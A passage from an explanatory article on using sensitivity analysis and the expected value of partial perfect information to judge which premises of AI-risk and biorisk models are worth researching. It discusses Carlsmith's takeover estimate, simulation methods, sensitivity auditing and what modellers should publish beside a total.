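| Total risk | 1.3% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Loss without the safeguard | 12.8 | 89.9 | 51.4 |
| Loss with the safeguard, including its cost | 26.4 | 65.0 | 45.7 |
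| Loss from the better choice | 12.8 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

A government that has to decide now buys the safeguard and expects to lose 45.7 units. If it could learn premise 5 first, it would buy the safeguard only in the dangerous case and expect to lose 38.9. The EVPPI is the difference, 6.8 units. Research that settled premise 5 would therefore be worth up to about a third of the safeguard's price. Real research would be worth less because it would leave some doubt.

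Now suppose premise 6 is equally likely to be 90% or 100%. The total is then 4.9% or 5.4%. The government buys the safeguard either way, so the EVPPI is zero, even though premise 6 still contributes to the spread of the total.

The structure also affects the value of information. If the separate 5% route exists and the safeguard halves that risk as well, the total is 6.2% even when premise 5 is 10%. The government would buy the safeguard in both cases, so learning premise 5 would be worth nothing for this decision. If the safeguard works only against the takeover that Carlsmith describes, learning premise 5 is worth almost the same as before. The modeller therefore has to know which routes a policy affects, which a total-risk figure doesn't show.

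For larger models, analysts estimate the EVPPI by simulation. In the basic method, they draw a value for the input of interest, simulate the other inputs many times to find the best choice given that value, and repeat this for many values. A thousand values with a thousand simulations each requires a million runs. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) shows that the method is also biased. When the estimated losses of several choices are noisy, the lowest estimate tends to be too low. With too few runs, chance alone can make the best choice seem to change, so that worthless information appears to have value.

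Health economists face the same difficulty when they decide whether another drug trial is worth its cost. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015), in *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value*, recommend using regression to fit a curve to the results of one ordinary simulation, which avoids the inner set of runs. They conclude that this makes the EVPPI practical for routine use in their field.

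### A prototype for biological risk

*Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026) applied the EVPPI to a large causal diagram. Marx built the system at a weekend hackathon in April 2026. A language model read a US report on biodefence and wrote chains of causes leading to harm. Other language model calls merged nodes that meant the same thing, then supplied a range for the probability of each node and the cost of each harm. A simulation ranked the nodes in several ways.

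One ranking used Birnbaum importance, the expected harm if a node's event happens minus the expected harm if it doesn't. This measures how much a perfect intervention at that node could achieve. The node for declining vaccine effectiveness ranked first by Birnbaum importance but only 13th among the intermediate nodes by EVPPI. A node for contradictory policies between government agencies ranked 42nd by Birnbaum importance and third by EVPPI. In this model, preventing the vaccines from losing effectiveness would greatly reduce expected harm, but learning more about how likely that loss is would be less useful for choosing the best intervention.

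The example shows how the method can separate what to fix from what to study, but it is poor evidence about biological risk. Marx is not an expert and could not judge the quality of the causal chains. The same inexpensive language model both proposed and checked the merges, so the checks may have been too lenient. Language models also refused some prompts about biology, so the diagram may underrepresent the risks those prompts covered. Marx advises against basing decisions on the rankings. Any EVPPI ranking also depends on the list of interventions, because information has no value unless it can change the choice among them.

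People can also estimate the value of information directly. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. Based on these forecasts, the average new question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Informativeness here means how far an answer would move a forecast, and whether that would change a decision depends on where the decision threshold lies.

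### Auditing what the analysis takes for granted

A sensitivity analysis can test only the ranges and structures that modellers give it. The safety model for Yucca Mountain, a proposed store for radioactive waste in Nevada, had 286 sub-models. One key input, the speed at which water seeps down through the rock, ranged from 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests deep in the mountain, which implied a speed of about three metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks, so no analysis within the original range could have revealed the error.

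Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, use this case to argue for sensitivity auditing, which examines the whole process of building and using a model. They set out seven rules, which ask an auditor to:

- check whether someone is using the model mainly to persuade;
- hunt for hidden assumptions;
- look for uncertainty that someone has shrunk or inflated to suit a conclusion;
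- find the sensitive assumptions before a critic does;
- make the model transparent enough for others to reproduce its results;
- check that the model addresses the right problem;
- focus on the key result and vary all the assumptions together.

A Dutch government institute calculated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands. Reviewers searched for the assumptions behind this figure and identified 35. The most influential assumptions also had the weakest support, and the most influential of all was that power lines cause leukaemia in the first place. The most troublesome assumptions were in numbers the institute had taken from other fields, rather than in its own calculation.

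The reviewers' ranges are the first thing to check in the analysis above, since nearly every result depends on them. They come from eleven people who agreed to assess an argument about AI catastrophe, and dropping the four most extreme answers to each premise was an arbitrary choice. Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about the subject are "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that the same is true of him. Another group might give ranges that don't overlap with these.

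The auditor might also ask whether research effort is going to the right premise. Saltelli and colleagues describe a habit the Dutch call "lampposting", after the drunk who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Forecasters have benchmark trends and prediction markets for premise 1, which accounts for 4% of the spread, but little except analogies with nuclear accidents and pandemics for premise 5, which accounts for 43%.

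Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that demands for transparency can be a pretext for delay, as critics alleged when a US budget office proposed stricter standards for risk assessments. A company that opposes an AI regulation could keep asking for another audit of the assumptions behind it. Auditors should look for exaggerated doubt as well as false confidence, and concentrate on assumptions that could change the decision.

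### What to publish beside a total

*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals and government agencies could require an uncertainty and sensitivity analysis with any modelling work, along with a discussion of its purpose, funding and assumptions where relevant. For a causal model of AI risk, a page or two would often be enough.

The page should give the range for every input and the source of that range, such as incident records, a panel of experts or the modeller's own guess. If the ranges come from a panel, each person's full set of answers should be available too, because averages for each premise don't show how answers on different premises are correlated.

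Readers need the total, its range, and the inputs that contribute most to that range. The range and the main inputs should be reported together because, as Saltelli and colleagues point out, an input's importance means something different when the total barely varies. The number of decimal places should match the uncertainty. Carlsmith's inputs are all multiples of five percentage points, and he sensibly rounds 5.1% to 5%.

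The modeller should report a separate total for each rival structure, even when they favour one. A reader who believes in a gradual route to disempowerment can then start from 9.9% instead of arguing about the six premises. Finally, the modeller should state which decision the total will inform and the threshold at which that decision would change, preferably before calculating the total, so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit the result.
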